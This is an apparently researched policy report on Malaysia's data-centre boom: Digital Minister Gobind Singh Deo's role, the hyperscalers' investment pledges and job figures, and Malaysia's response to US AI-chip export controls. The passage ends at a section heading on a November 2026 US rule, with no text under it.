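# Gobind Singh Deo on Malaysia's data-centre boom and hyperscaler investment

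## How the boom began, and what the Digital Minister controls

Gobind Singh Deo is a Malaysian lawyer and politician who has been the country's Digital Minister since 12 December 2023. He is the first to hold the post, which Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim created by splitting the old Ministry of Communications and Digital in two. Gobind was Minister of Communications and Multimedia from May 2018 to February 2020, and since March 2025 he has chaired the Democratic Action Party, part of the governing coalition. While he has been Digital Minister, foreign technology companies have rushed to put data centres in Malaysia, many of them in Johor, the southern state that borders Singapore.

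A data centre is a building full of servers that store data and run software, including AI models, for users elsewhere. Hyperscalers are companies that run cloud computing at very large scale, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. A data centre's size is usually measured by the maximum electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. A half-empty centre may draw much less than its maximum. *Speech by SMS Low Yen Ling at the TM Nxera Data Centre* (Low, 2024) describes a Johor project whose ground-breaking Gobind attended in July 2024. The project has 64 MW in its first phase, room to grow to 200 MW, and a joint investment of up to RM1.15 billion over five years. The ringgit (RM) traded at roughly 4.4 to the US dollar in early 2025.

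### Who decides what

A company that wants to build a data centre in Malaysia needs tax relief, electricity, water, land and several permits, and Gobind's ministry does not control most of these.

The ministry's most direct influence is over tax relief. Two agencies work on digital investment. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) belongs to the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), and the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC) belongs to Gobind's ministry. The main incentive is the Digital Ecosystem Acceleration scheme. It lets a new company choose either an allowance worth 60 or 100 percent of its capital spending or a special tax rate of 10 or 15 percent, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO). MIDA receives the applications, and MITI wrote the efficiency standards applicants must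 meet, according to *Data Centres Under the Environmental Spotlight* by the law firm Rajah & Tann. MDEC runs a second programme, Malaysia Digital status, whose benefits vary case by case and can include tax exemptions, duty-free imports and passes for foreign specialists.

The Energy Commission regulates electricity and the National Water Services Commission (SPAN) regulates water services. Both come under the energy and water ministry. MITI handles the export permits that now apply to advanced AI chips.

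Data centres also need planning permission, which Rajah & Tann stress comes from the local planning authority and does not cover environmental impact. A project that needs an environmental assessment must get that approval separately, and the one-stop centre that coordinates the paperwork can grant neither. Gobind described a similar split in May 2026, when he said that federal agencies handle national approvals while the states manage water supply and local authority approvals, according to The Star's *State govts part of Data Centre Task Force, says Gobind* (2026). A state that does not want a data centre therefore has ways to stop it that the Digital Minister lacks. His ministry administers laws on matters such as personal data, cyber security and data sharing, but none of them is a licensing law for data centres.

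The Data Centre Task Force (DCTF), which the Digital Minister and the MITI minister chair jointly, is meant to coordinate all this. In November 2025, the deputy trade minister Liew Chin Tong told parliament that its members include the Energy Commission, SPAN, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (the communications regulator) and MDEC, according to Choy's *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity*. His list did not include the states, but Gobind was inviting them to join by May 2026.

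In practice, the agencies use the DCTF to compare notes on applications. Gobind called it "a committee for us to bring together relevant aspects" of applications, according to The Sun's *Malaysia’s data centre framework to boost digital economy by October 2025*. The Star's summary in *Keeping data centres in check* (2026) gives it a bigger role, overseeing planning, investment approvals and the industry's growth. The two descriptions are compatible if "overseeing" means coordinating, which it probably does, because Liew told parliament in the same November session that the government still planned to set up a single licensing authority. A year later, in November 2026, there was still no dedicated law. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that Johari Abdul Ghani, by then MITI minister, was considering one that would let the government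 monitor data centres' operations.

Gobind's share of the work grew in 2025. At its meeting on 21 July, the DCTF agreed that the Digital Ministry would lead development of a national Data Centre Framework. The two ministries announced the framework the next day, to take effect in October, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia new data centre framework and GBI tool* (2025). AMRO describes it as overarching guidelines on coordination, approval and sustainability for new projects and expansions of existing ones. Gobind therefore co-chairs the DCTF and leads work on the framework, but he does not approve the power, water or site for a project.

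### Why Johor

Malaysia had data centres long before the boom, but they were small and served mainly Malaysian users. Most stood in the Klang Valley, the region around Kuala Lumpur, where the government had developed the town of Cyberjaya as a digital hub in the 1990s. The idea of Malaysia as a hub for other countries' computing is newer. In *Keynote Address at the Data Centre Nexus*, Liew (2025) dated its take-off to 2021 and credited the arrival of the hyperscalers. Gobind took office two years later, which limits how much of the boom anyone can attribute to him.

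The decisive push came from Singapore, which stopped approving large new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because it was short of land and worried about their energy use. Demand spilled over the border into Johor, which is close enough to use Singapore's dense network of undersea cables with little delay and for engineers based in Singapore to come over when something breaks. Johor also had more room, and Malaysian electricity was the cheapest among the five large Southeast Asian economies that AMRO compared. Singapore has approved new centres again since 2022, but on sustainability terms that AMRO thinks hyperscalers will find hard to meet economically, so the demand did not return.

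AMRO adds that Malaysia attracted companies from both the United States and China because they regarded it as neutral ground. It also says that the price advantage may be shrinking, since a tariff revision in July 2025 could raise data centres' electricity bills by 10 to 14 percent.

The effect on the map was quick. Johor had almost no capacity in 2020. By 2024, in figures that AMRO compiled from the property consultancy Knight Frank, it had 396.9 MW of Malaysia's 504.9 MW, or 79 percent, in just 12 data centres. The Klang Valley had 37 centres and only 107 MW. The averages work out at about 33 MW per site in Johor and 3 MW in the Klang Valley, which is why a writer who counts buildings and one who counts megawatts can name different places as the country's largest market. (AMRO also writes that more than half of Johor's centres exceed 100 MW. That cannot be true of 12 centres totalling 397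 MW, so it presumably refers to their planned full size.)

AMRO puts Malaysia's total capacity at 0.86 to 1 GW at the end of 2025 and projects 3 to 4 GW by 2029. Future supply in the same set of figures is 1,313 MW across 61 sites, including 899 MW in Johor. Adding that to the 2024 stock gives about 1.8 GW, so reaching even 3 GW by 2029 would take many projects that were not yet on the list. Some have appeared since. In November 2026, Malaysia had more than half of the data-centre capacity under construction in a group of Southeast Asian countries that included Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines, according to The Jakarta Post's *Google unveils $15b data center investment in Malaysia* (2026).

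### What the companies have promised

The 2024 sums for four of the five best-known investors come from the companies' own announcements, namely Microsoft (2024), Google's *Advancing Malaysia Together* (2024), Amazon's *AWS launches infrastructure region in Malaysia* and Oracle (2024). The figures for the fifth, TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, come from a social-media post by Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, then MITI minister, after he met a TikTok vice president. Bernama's *ByteDance plans RM10 bln investment in AI, to make Malaysia regional hub* (2024) reported the post. The information on Google's second commitment, from November 2026, comes from press reports.

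| Company | Announced | Sum | Period | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2 May 2024 | US$2.2bn | Four years | None at first; Johor Bahru since 2025 |
| Google | 30 May 2024 | US$2bn | None stated | Elmina Business Park, Selangor |
| ByteDance | 7 June 2024 | About RM10bn, plus RM1.5bn | None stated | Sedenak Tech Park, Johor (for the RM1.5bn) |
| AWS | August 2024 | US$6.2bn | Through 2038 | None stated |
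| Oracle | 2 October 2024 | More than US$6.5bn | None stated | None stated |
| Google | 4 November 2026 | US$15bn | Two years | Puncak Alam and Serendah, Selangor; Port Dickson, Negeri Sembilan |

Google's plans have changed the most. The company broke ground at Elmina, outside Kuala Lumpur, in October 2024 (Google, 2024). Two years later, that centre was running and Google committed a further RM61 billion to new campuses at three more sites, according to SoyaCincau's *Google to build new data centres in Port Dickson, Puncak Alam, Serendah* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Google unveils $15 billion data centre investment in Malaysia* (2026) gives the US$15 billion figure and the two-year period. The new money is in addition to the original US$2 billion.

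In November 2025, Microsoft announced a second Malaysian cloud region (a cluster of data centres that serves one area), to be built in Johor Bahru, after opening its first in Greater Kuala Lumpur earlier that year (Microsoft, 2025). The new region is part of the US$2.2 billion investment Microsoft announced in 2024, according to Developing Telecoms' *Microsoft gears up for second cloud region in Malaysia*, so counting the two announcements separately would count the same money twice. The US$2.2 billion also covers AI training for 200,000 people.

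The ByteDance sum is the least certain of the set. Tengku Zafrul called it a proposed investment, and DatacenterDynamics' *TikTok owner ByteDance to expand Malaysia data center footprint* included no further details from the company. ByteDance does have a presence in Malaysia as the anchor tenant on a campus owned by another operator, Bridge Data Centres. This is one way a hyperscaler can occupy a lot of capacity without owning the building.

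The pace of spending in the table varies widely. AWS's US$6.2 billion, spread evenly to 2038, comes to a little over US$400 million a year, while Google's US$15 billion comes to US$7.5 billion a year. MIDA writes in its promotional article *From Scale to Purpose* that much of the tech giants' capital is flowing into Johor, but the only Johor sites in the table are Microsoft's second region and ByteDance's expansion. MIDA may still be right, since AWS and Oracle named no town, but the companies' announcements don't establish it.

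The announcements also reflect the division of authority. Tengku Zafrul is the only Malaysian minister quoted in AWS's and Oracle's announcements. In Google's May 2024 announcement, he appears in the main text, while Gobind is one of six other ministers quoted in a list at the end. But in November 2025, Microsoft quoted Gobind.

### Why the totals disagree

Officials and advisers have published investment totals that differ by tens of billions of ringgit. Much of the confusion goes away once each figure is labelled as announced (a company says it will spend the money), approved (the authorities have cleared the project) or realised (the company has spent it).

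*Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*, by the law firm Mallesons, says Microsoft, AWS, Google and Oracle have "collectively invested" US$23.3 billion to date. The four companies' own 2024 announcements add up to US$16.9 billion, all of it money they planned to spend, in AWS's case over more than a decade. The US$23.3 billion is best read as announced investment. It has no clear start or end date, and US$6.4 billion of it has no match in those announcements. Google's later US$15 billion does not explain the gap, because adding it brings the total to US$31.9 billion. MIDA counts "more than" US$16 billion in announcements from a longer list of companies that includes ByteDance and the chip designer Nvidia.

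Gobind told parliament on 18 February 2025 that Malaysia had "attracted" RM114.7 billion (about US$26 billion) of investment for data-centre development. The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not disrupt data centres* reports the figure but gives no period for it. "Attracted" could mean any of the three things, but MIDA uses the same verb for approved investment, and Gobind probably did too.

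Even so, Gobind's RM114.7 billion is hard to reconcile with two figures from Liew, the deputy minister. In May 2025 Liew gave RM184.7 billion for 2021 to December 2024, about 60 percent more than Gobind had given three months earlier. In November he told parliament that the government had approved 143 data-centre projects worth RM144.4 billion between 2021 and June 2025, a smaller sum over a longer period. Liew's two totals probably differ because they cover different categories. The larger included cloud computing, data hosting "and others" as well as data centres, while the smaller seems to cover data-centre projects alone. Gobind's figure may also be a narrow count, or it may stop at an earlier date, but it is impossible to tell without a stated period.

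The RM85.4 billion figure is clearer. MIDA gives it as the data-centre share of the RM285.2 billion in investment approved across the whole economy from January to September 2025. If MIDA's category matches Liew's broad one, Malaysia approved nearly half as much in those nine months as in the previous four years. The figure is still the amount applicants said they would spend.

It is harder to tell what a total of US$35 billion for Johor alone measures. AMRO breaks down capacity by state but not investment, and the totals from Gobind, Liew and MIDA are national, so none of them shows whether the Johor figure is announced or approved, or which years it covers. The figure is not implausible, since it is equal to about 84 percent of Liew's broad national total to the end of 2024, which he valued at US$41.7 billion, and Johor had 79 percent of the country's capacity that year.

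None of these totals measures money spent. Adding them together would also count some investment twice, since a sum that a company announces one year can reappear as an approved project the next. Better evidence of realised investment comes from the AWS and Microsoft regions that have opened, Google's working centre at Elmina, and metered electricity use. Energy Commission data cited in Choy show that Malaysia's data centres were drawing 603 MW in June 2025, compared with the 1,276 MW that their operators had declared as maximum demand.

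## The economic case for a regional AI hub, 2024 to 2026

Gobind makes three claims for data centres, usually together: hosting them brings investment, builds local skills and suppliers, and gives Malaysia its own AI capability. The investment has come, although much of it pays for imported equipment. There is less evidence of new jobs, and no rule reserves any of the foreign companies' computing capacity for the Malaysian government.

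### How the argument developed

In July 2024, Gobind argued that multi-billion-ringgit data-centre projects had merits despite the resources they use, according to The Star's *Gobind*. Critics doubted that the benefits spread very far, because data centres do not create long-term jobs the way other foreign investment does.

He gave a fuller answer a month later, in an interview with the business publication The Edge that MIDA carried as *Data centres crucial to draw investments* (2024). Gobind said ministries and companies want solutions that rely on AI. Because AI runs on data and needs a lot of data-centre capacity, he argued, a country should have that infrastructure within its own jurisdiction. He expected new companies to grow up around the technology, earn more than older industries and hire people. If he is right, a count of data-centre technicians leaves out most of the jobs that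 matter. Gobind added that hosting data centres creates a "buzz" that attracts other global investors, and that a country that steps back now may regret it when it is too late.

The argument is weakest on where the servers should be. A company in Kuala Lumpur can rent computing power from a data centre in Singapore or Virginia, so the usefulness of AI doesn't by itself show that Malaysia should host the servers. Speed, legal control over data and security of supply are possible reasons to want them nearby, but each has to be argued separately.

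At Davos in January 2025, Gobind talked mainly about attracting projects. He said in CGTN Europe's *Malaysia heralds its data hub future* (2025) that the idea was "to position Malaysia as a hub for data centres". He argued that countries with slow approvals lose projects to faster ones, and he partly credited Malaysia's fast-track systems for the investments that Google, Microsoft and AWS had announced.

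That August, a press release Gobind signed for the Ministry of Digital linked the 13th Malaysia Plan, the government's development plan for 2026 to 2030, to the goal of making Malaysia an "AI Nation" and a regional producer of digital technology by 2030. Four days later, he told an industry conference that the goal was to become "a regional hub for high-tech, eco-friendly data centres", according to The Star's *Malaysia on track to become regional hub for high-tech data centres*. He now presented data centres as part of a sequence that starts with 5G connectivity, then moves to data and the computing power to use it. In Asia News Network's *Malaysia’s digital roadmap going strong* (2025), he said that workers would also need retraining and that whatever the government did had to benefit the public eventually.

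In 2026 Gobind put less emphasis on the buildings. At a data-centre launch in May, he said an AI-ready nation also needs talent and a wider ecosystem, according to Scoop.my's *Malaysia targets AI-ready nation status by 2030* (2026). The Star's *Sights set on digital dominance* (2026) reported that in August he said the measure of success was not the number of data centres but "the value we create around them". He wanted home-grown technology and intellectual property, skilled professionals and exports of digital services across Southeast Asia, which is close to the standard his critics had applied since 2024.

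The government's Malaysia Digital 2030 action plan, which Anwar launched on 29 June 2026, aims to raise the digital economy's share of GDP to 30 percent and create 500,000 high-value digital jobs by 2030, according to Bernama's *PM Anwar Launches MD2030 Action Plan* (2026). Gobind's ministry leads the plan as a whole, but the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, leads the part on data centres and cloud computing, while Gobind leads the part on trust and security. On 27 November the Digital Ministry launched its own strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, with five targets and the same AI-nation goal, according to The Star's *Digital Ministry launches five-year plan to drive AI nation goal* (2026).

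At a handover of donated laptops in Petaling Jaya on 5 December 2026, Gobind said that data centres and computing capability are essential if Malaysia is to be ready for AI, and that the country cannot wait until the technology arrives to think about them. He compared the work to building the national electricity grid, which took heavy investment, expertise and a safe legal framework before anyone could use the power, according to Astro Awani's *Pembangunan pusat data penting untuk kuasai teknologi AI* (2026). The comparison is a fair argument for building early, but a weaker one about who benefits, because a national grid exists to supply people in the country, while a data centre can sell all its capacity to customers abroad.

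### How much of the money stays in Malaysia

The companies' commitments support Gobind's claim that hosting brings investment. His August 2025 speech also shows that the RM114.7 billion he had given parliament without a period was the value of data-centre and cloud investments Malaysia approved between 2021 and 2023. That period ends a year before the one covered by Liew's RM184.7 billion, which explains at least part of the gap between the two totals.

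Malaysia's gain from data centres depends on where the companies spend their money. AMRO estimates that only about 30 percent of the value added from data centres' capital spending (roughly, the wages, profits and rents it generates) stays in Malaysia. Most of that comes from construction, including the cement, steel and glass used. Most of the servers, network switches, generators and biometric scanners come from abroad. If the same share held for Google's latest US$15 billion, about US$4.5 billion would become income in Malaysia.

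Malaysia benefits more once a centre is running. AMRO estimates the local share of value added in operating spending at about 70 percent, mainly through leases and utility bills. It also counts as exports the cloud services that foreign customers buy from Malaysian sites. The local share is probably lower for a hyperscaler that owns its building, because it pays no rent. Because electricity is a major part of the local gain, Malaysia tends to earn the most from the centres that strain its power supply the most.

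The state that hosts a data centre does not necessarily share in the gains. *AI and climate considerations*, a 2026 policy paper by Zaikariah and Loo for the think tank ISIS Malaysia (the Institute of Strategic and International Studies), draws on 15 anonymous interviews across four countries. In one, an official involved in Johor's approvals said the state earns little directly from data centres. Landowners keep the proceeds of land sales, and corporate income tax goes to the federal government, which has given up some of it through incentives. The state is betting that start-ups, suppliers and skilled people will gather around the infrastructure later. This is only one official's account, but it suggests why a state could grow impatient with a boom that looks successful to the federal government.

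Data centres now contribute to Malaysia's measured economic output, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But GDP overstates the local benefit because it counts everything produced in Malaysia, including profits that belong to foreign owners.

Gobind prefers to measure progress by the digital economy's share of GDP, which he said rose from 23.3 percent in 2023 to 25.5 percent in 2025. That met the government's target for 2025. Reaching 30 percent by 2030 would take an increase of about 0.9 percentage points a year, slightly less than the recent pace. But the digital economy includes much more than data centres, so meeting the 2030 target would not show that hosting them caused the growth.

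### Jobs, skills and suppliers

Ministers and companies have used very different numbers for jobs, partly because they count different things.

| Jobs | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,300 | Data-centre and cloud investments approved from 2021 to 2023 | Gobind, in The Star |
| 1,429 | Jobs the data-centre sector created from 2021 to 2025 | Zaikariah and Loo |
| 30 to 50 | Permanent staff at most data centres once they are running | AMRO |
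| 26,500 | Jobs that Google's first US$2 billion should support | The Edge, in MIDA |
| 30,900 | Projection for the data-centre sector by 2030 | Zaikariah and Loo |

Gobind's figure of 2,300 jobs is higher than Zaikariah and Loo's 1,429, even though it covers fewer years. His figure includes cloud services, and it may count jobs that companies promised when they applied for approval. Both figures are small. RM114.7 billion for 2,300 jobs is about RM50 million per job. Zaikariah and Loo cite an estimate that each direct job supports another 3.2 elsewhere in the economy, which would bring their total to about 6,000, compared with 2.4 million jobs in manufacturing. Even the projection of 30,900 jobs would be about 6 percent of the 500,000 digital jobs that the government wants by 2030.

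In a written reply to parliament in October 2026, the human resources minister, R. Ramanan, conceded that the number of jobs for Malaysians is not directly proportional to the investment announced. Much of the money, he wrote, goes on equipment, electrical infrastructure and cooling. Ramanan gave no figure for the jobs created so far, according to Malaysiakini's *Number of data centre jobs not proportional to announced investment value* (2026).

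Ramanan also said that most of the jobs are high-value and need specialised technical skills. Zaikariah and Loo, however, say that a large 100 MW centre may employ a few hundred people to run it, most of them in low-paid cleaning and security work. Both could be right if the minister left out contractors' staff, but it's hard to tell without a published breakdown.

None of this refutes Gobind's argument in The Edge, which was about jobs at companies that use AI. Google's forecast of 26,500 jobs probably includes some of those, but it is still bold. The Edge compared it with Google's figures for Loudoun County, Virginia, where the company invested US$3 billion and its operations supported about 3,500 jobs, including indirect ones. The Malaysian forecast implies more than eleven times as many jobs per dollar. Lower wages and wider use of Google's cloud could explain some of the difference,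 but Zaikariah and Loo write that no independent study has assessed whether Malaysia is realising the economic possibilities of its data centres.

They also compare the sector's few jobs with the 4.2 million Malaysian workers whose jobs are highly exposed to generative AI. That comparison has little bearing on whether to host data centres, because, as they concede, AI will displace workers whether or not the servers are in Malaysia.

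A shortage of skilled workers limits how many of the good jobs Malaysians can take. AMRO reports that the industry lacks graduates with the right training in IT infrastructure, hardware and environmental controls, and that many qualified people leave. About 60 percent of the 1.8 million Malaysians working abroad are in Singapore. Hosting data centres has at least prompted some training. AWS runs a skills programme with MDEC, and Johor has a course for data-centre technicians. Ramanan's ministry held workshops with the industry in 2025 to identify the skills that companies need.

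Local suppliers have a mixed record. Liew, the deputy trade minister, argued in May 2025 that data centres could become the largest buyers of local technology, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia develops data centres to become technology nation* (2025). AMRO reports that smaller centres that rent out space use simple racks, most of which Malaysian companies make. Hyperscalers prefer integrated racks with computing, power and cooling built in, which mostly come from abroad or from foreign manufacturers with factories in Malaysia. These factories provide assembly work, but the shift to hyperscale sites moves demand away from the simple racks that Malaysian firms already supply.

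The government can push for more through the Digital Ecosystem Acceleration scheme, where the size of a company's tax break depends partly on how many full-time local employees it has and whether it helps develop local vendors. Gobind can also point to Malaysian operators. In a Ministry of Digital speech, he praised Basis Bay's second Cyberjaya data centre as "Made by Malaysians, Made in Malaysia", though Basis Bay has a foreign partner, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres.

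### Whose compute is it?

Zaikariah and Loo found no requirement or incentive for commercial data centres to allocate compute (the processing capacity available to train or run AI models) to government workloads. Agencies that wanted to use the centres would also lack a procurement framework for doing so. Malaysian companies can rent capacity, but only as ordinary customers.

Malaysia's AI roadmap for 2021 to 2025 prioritised agriculture, healthcare, smart cities, education and public services. In their ISIS Malaysia critique, Zaikariah and Loo argue that these mostly need small, specialised systems. A single mid-range server, for example, would usually be enough to run flood forecasting. The new centres hold dense clusters of advanced chips that serve global technology companies, many of which train or run large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Zaikariah and Loo conclude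 that the foreign-owned build-up contradicts the roadmap's domestic priorities, and that Malaysia may end up subsidising foreign companies' computing without getting much local innovation in return.

There is strong evidence that the two efforts are disconnected, but weaker evidence that one harms the other, since foreign centres would have to take something that domestic projects need, such as power, engineers or public money. The roadmap predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what Malaysians want from AI now. If public services need so little compute, a lack of it is probably not what holds them back. Zaikariah and Loo themselves found that Johor's river, tide, flood and water-quality data sit with separate agencies that do not share them in real time. A few reserved racks would not fix that, but the National Data Bank, which Gobind's ministry promised in August 2025 as a shared store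 of government datasets, might help more.

Some evidence supports Gobind's view that location matters. A start-up that builds language models told Zaikariah and Loo that it moved work from the United States to AWS's Malaysian region once the region opened. Shorter distances also reduce delay. But the start-ups still depend on foreign software and licences, and Zaikariah and Loo regard reliance on foreign advanced chips as unavoidable.

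Gobind's ministry does not appear to have answered the paper directly. The nearest thing to a reply was deputy digital minister Wilson Ugak Kumbong's statement to parliament on 18 November 2026 that the priority was to turn data-centre investment into highly skilled jobs and lasting economic value (The Star, *Data centre investments must bring high-skilled jobs, boost AI and cybersecurity*, 2026). Gobind had told parliament in June that sovereignty includes Malaysia "making its own decisions on the use of AI" (Bernama, *AI Nation*, 2026). That is a reasonable case for keeping servers under Malaysian law, but legal authority over a data centre does not give Malaysians any of its computing capacity.

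Anwar's policy of admitting only AI-related data centres does not secure any either. The prime minister said in February 2026 that the government had restricted other new centres for nearly two years to protect power and water supplies, according to Media Selangor's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centres to ease power strain* (2026). A data-centre operator told Zaikariah and Loo that customers do not have to disclose what they run. Officials can check rack density and cooling type, but a building designed for AI can host ordinary cloud services, and a real AI workload can serve users anywhere.

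Malaysia can build capability more directly by paying for its own compute. The 2026 budget set aside RM2 billion for a Sovereign AI Cloud, about 3 percent of Google's latest commitment. Liew told parliament the government would also have a dedicated data centre for its own data, Bernama reported. Tengku Zafrul said a RM10 billion private-sector project by Malaysia's YTL Power and Nvidia would produce a Malaysian large language model, according to Bernama.

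Zaikariah and Loo would go further and approve a data centre only if it reserves a fixed percentage of its capacity for government agencies, though they do not say what percentage. A working group of officials, local authorities and hyperscalers would first estimate how much capacity the country's AI projects need, and could then ask existing centres for a share as well. Australia's published expectations of data-centre developers already include access to compute for start-ups.

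## US controls on AI chips and Malaysia's response, 2025 to 2026

Malaysia's AI data centres depend on chips from American companies, above all Nvidia, and the United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China. Officials in Washington worry about two ways around that restriction. Somebody could buy chips for a Malaysian data centre and send them on to China, or a Chinese company could train or run its AI models on chips that stay in Malaysia, usually over the internet. A Malaysian permit for chip exports can only affect the shipments, because a company that rents computing power takes only data out of the country.

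Until November 2026, renting AI chips through the cloud was generally outside US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the US Commerce Department, advised in 2009 that they did not cover cloud computing power and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023, however, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even one outside China. BIS confirmed this in guidance in May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore needed US permission to install top Nvidia chips in its own data centre in Johor, but not to rent the same chips in someone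 else's.

Chinese demand is probably a large part of the market. People in the industry estimate that it accounts for about half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW of capacity (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The true share is hard to know because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to collect some information on customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

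### The diffusion rule and the 7 percent cap

The Biden administration tried to deal with both routes by limiting how many chips went abroad. Its AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued a week before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, divided countries into three tiers, according to the law firm Covington. Tier one was the United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Tier three was China, Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. All other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, were in tier two.

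A tier-two country faced a national cap for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP, the US government's measure of a chip's computing power), or roughly 50,000 of the graphics processors (GPUs) then used for AI. AmInvestment Bank estimated that 50,000 GPUs would need only 116 MW, Teo reports in *US chip rule could hamper data centre growth in M'sia*. A single large Johor campus can exceed that. A security agreement with Washington could have doubled the cap.

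American hyperscalers that passed a vetting process were exempt from the national cap and could ship chips to data centres in most countries without a separate licence each time. In return, they could place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside tier one, and no more than 7 percent in any one tier-two country.

A hyperscaler with one million identical AI chips worldwide could have put up to 250,000 of them outside tier one, including at most 70,000 in Malaysia. Those 70,000 chips would need about 162 MW at AmInvestment's ratio of power to chips. To put 100,000 chips in Malaysia, the company would have had to own about 1.43 million worldwide. A company's cap therefore rose as it built more at home, and could exceed the limit for the whole country.

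RHB Research, also in Teo, compared the 1.4 GW of data centres that Malaysia had running, under construction or committed with 7 percent of the 20.4 GW in the United States, and judged Malaysia to be well under the threshold. But 7 percent of 20.4 GW is 1.43 GW, so by this measure Malaysia was barely under it. The measure was also wrong, because the rule applied to each company's AI computing power, not a country's megawatts. RHB's prediction that Chinese developers and customers would be affected most was better founded.

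Liew, the deputy trade minister, responded for Malaysia on 16 January, saying that existing data centres would be unaffected and that the government would wait and see, according to Bernama's *US AI Chip Export Restrictions Will Not Impact Malaysia’s Existing Data Centres* (2025). He told parliament in February that e-commerce, media and data storage would carry on as normal but that Malaysia might have trouble developing AI data centres, The Star reported. The government wanted AI data centres more than any other kind, so this was a significant concession.

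The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The caps never limited construction in Malaysia, although the prospect of them may have affected some plans. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

### Missing servers, hard drives and a task force

By the time the caps ended, a criminal case in Singapore had drawn attention to server shipments through the country to Malaysia. In early 2025, Singapore's police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud over sales of servers worth US$390 million. Fortune reported that the men had allegedly misled the suppliers about who would end up with the servers. Singapore's government said the servers, which came from Dell and Supermicro, had gone on to Malaysia and might have contained Nvidia chips, but it did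 not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

Tengku Zafrul, then trade minister, told the Financial Times that US authorities believed the chips had reached China through Malaysia. He added that investigators had found no evidence of them arriving at the Malaysian data centre that had supposedly bought them, according to The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements*. That may help the data centre, but it does little for Malaysia's case, because the chips must have gone elsewhere if they entered the country and never reached their stated buyer. MITI said nobody had breached the Strategic Trade Act 2010 (STA), which requires a permit for sensitive goods to leave or pass through Malaysia, since the chips were not on the Act's list of controlled items.

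Nvidia's Singapore sales, which fed suspicion in Washington, are weaker evidence than they seem. The company's Singapore office accounted for nearly a quarter of its sales, but customers elsewhere use Singapore as a billing address. Shipments to Singapore brought in only 1 or 2 percent of revenue, according to Fortune.

In the same March 2025 interview, Zafrul said that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that he had formed a task force with Gobind to tighten regulation of data centres. This may have been the Data Centre Task Force, which is chaired by the holders of the same two posts, but neither The Star nor Fortune named it. Zafrul also warned that enforcement "might sound easy, but it's not", because a chip passes through so many suppliers and server makers before it reaches a user.

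The next allegation was that Chinese engineers had used Nvidia chips inside Malaysia, which did not require moving the chips out of the country. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the engineers had flown in that March with hard drives full of data, used it to build AI models in Malaysian data centres, and planned to take the models home. They carried 80 terabytes of data, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

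MITI said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It said data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, but that circumventing export controls was illegal. It is unclear which Malaysian control the engineers could have circumvented, since MITI said in the same statement that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods. China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese companies to follow local law and opposed pressure on other countries to restrict their cooperation with China.

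By July, the Trump administration was reportedly drafting a rule to limit chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, but Malaysia acted before the United States did.

### The July 2025 permit rule

On 14 July 2025, MITI announced that exporting, transhipping or moving high-performance US-origin AI chips through Malaysia would require a strategic trade permit, with immediate effect. Companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. MITI used the STA's "catch-all" power, which covers goods not on the controlled list, and said it was closing a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips*.

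The directive that gave the rule legal force is narrower than the announcement. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, explains that the directive covers chips above set performance levels, as well as computers and information-security equipment that meet similar specifications. But an exporter must give the 30 days' notice only if it knows or has reason to believe that someone may use the goods for a "restricted activity", which means work on weapons of mass destruction or dealings with people engaged in it. An exporter who gives notice submits an assessment form, and the Strategic Trade Secretariat then decides whether the shipment needs a permit.

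The weapons condition matters because the suspected trade is mostly in chips for commercial AI. A trader sending servers to a Chinese chatbot company could say it had no reason to suspect a weapons link and, on a plain reading of the directive, would then not have to give notice. Rahmat Lim & Partners left open whether MITI would still require notice in every case, as the ministry's announcement implied. The directive is broader than the announcement in one respect, because it applies to advanced chips from any country.

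A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million. An individual who does so faces a fine of up to RM10 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. The maximum penalties for an unknowing breach are half these.

The rule does not cover importing chips into Malaysia, which still requires no licence, or using them there. It would not have stopped the engineers from making their trip with the hard drives.

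It is also unclear how much the Zafrul-Gobind task force contributed to the directive, which came from the Strategic Trade Controller, an official under MITI. If the task force was the Data Centre Task Force, its clearest product that summer was the national Data Centre Framework, which by AMRO's description is not about chips. The data-centre law that the government was still considering in November 2026 would cover the use of advanced chips.

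### Washington's rule of November 2026

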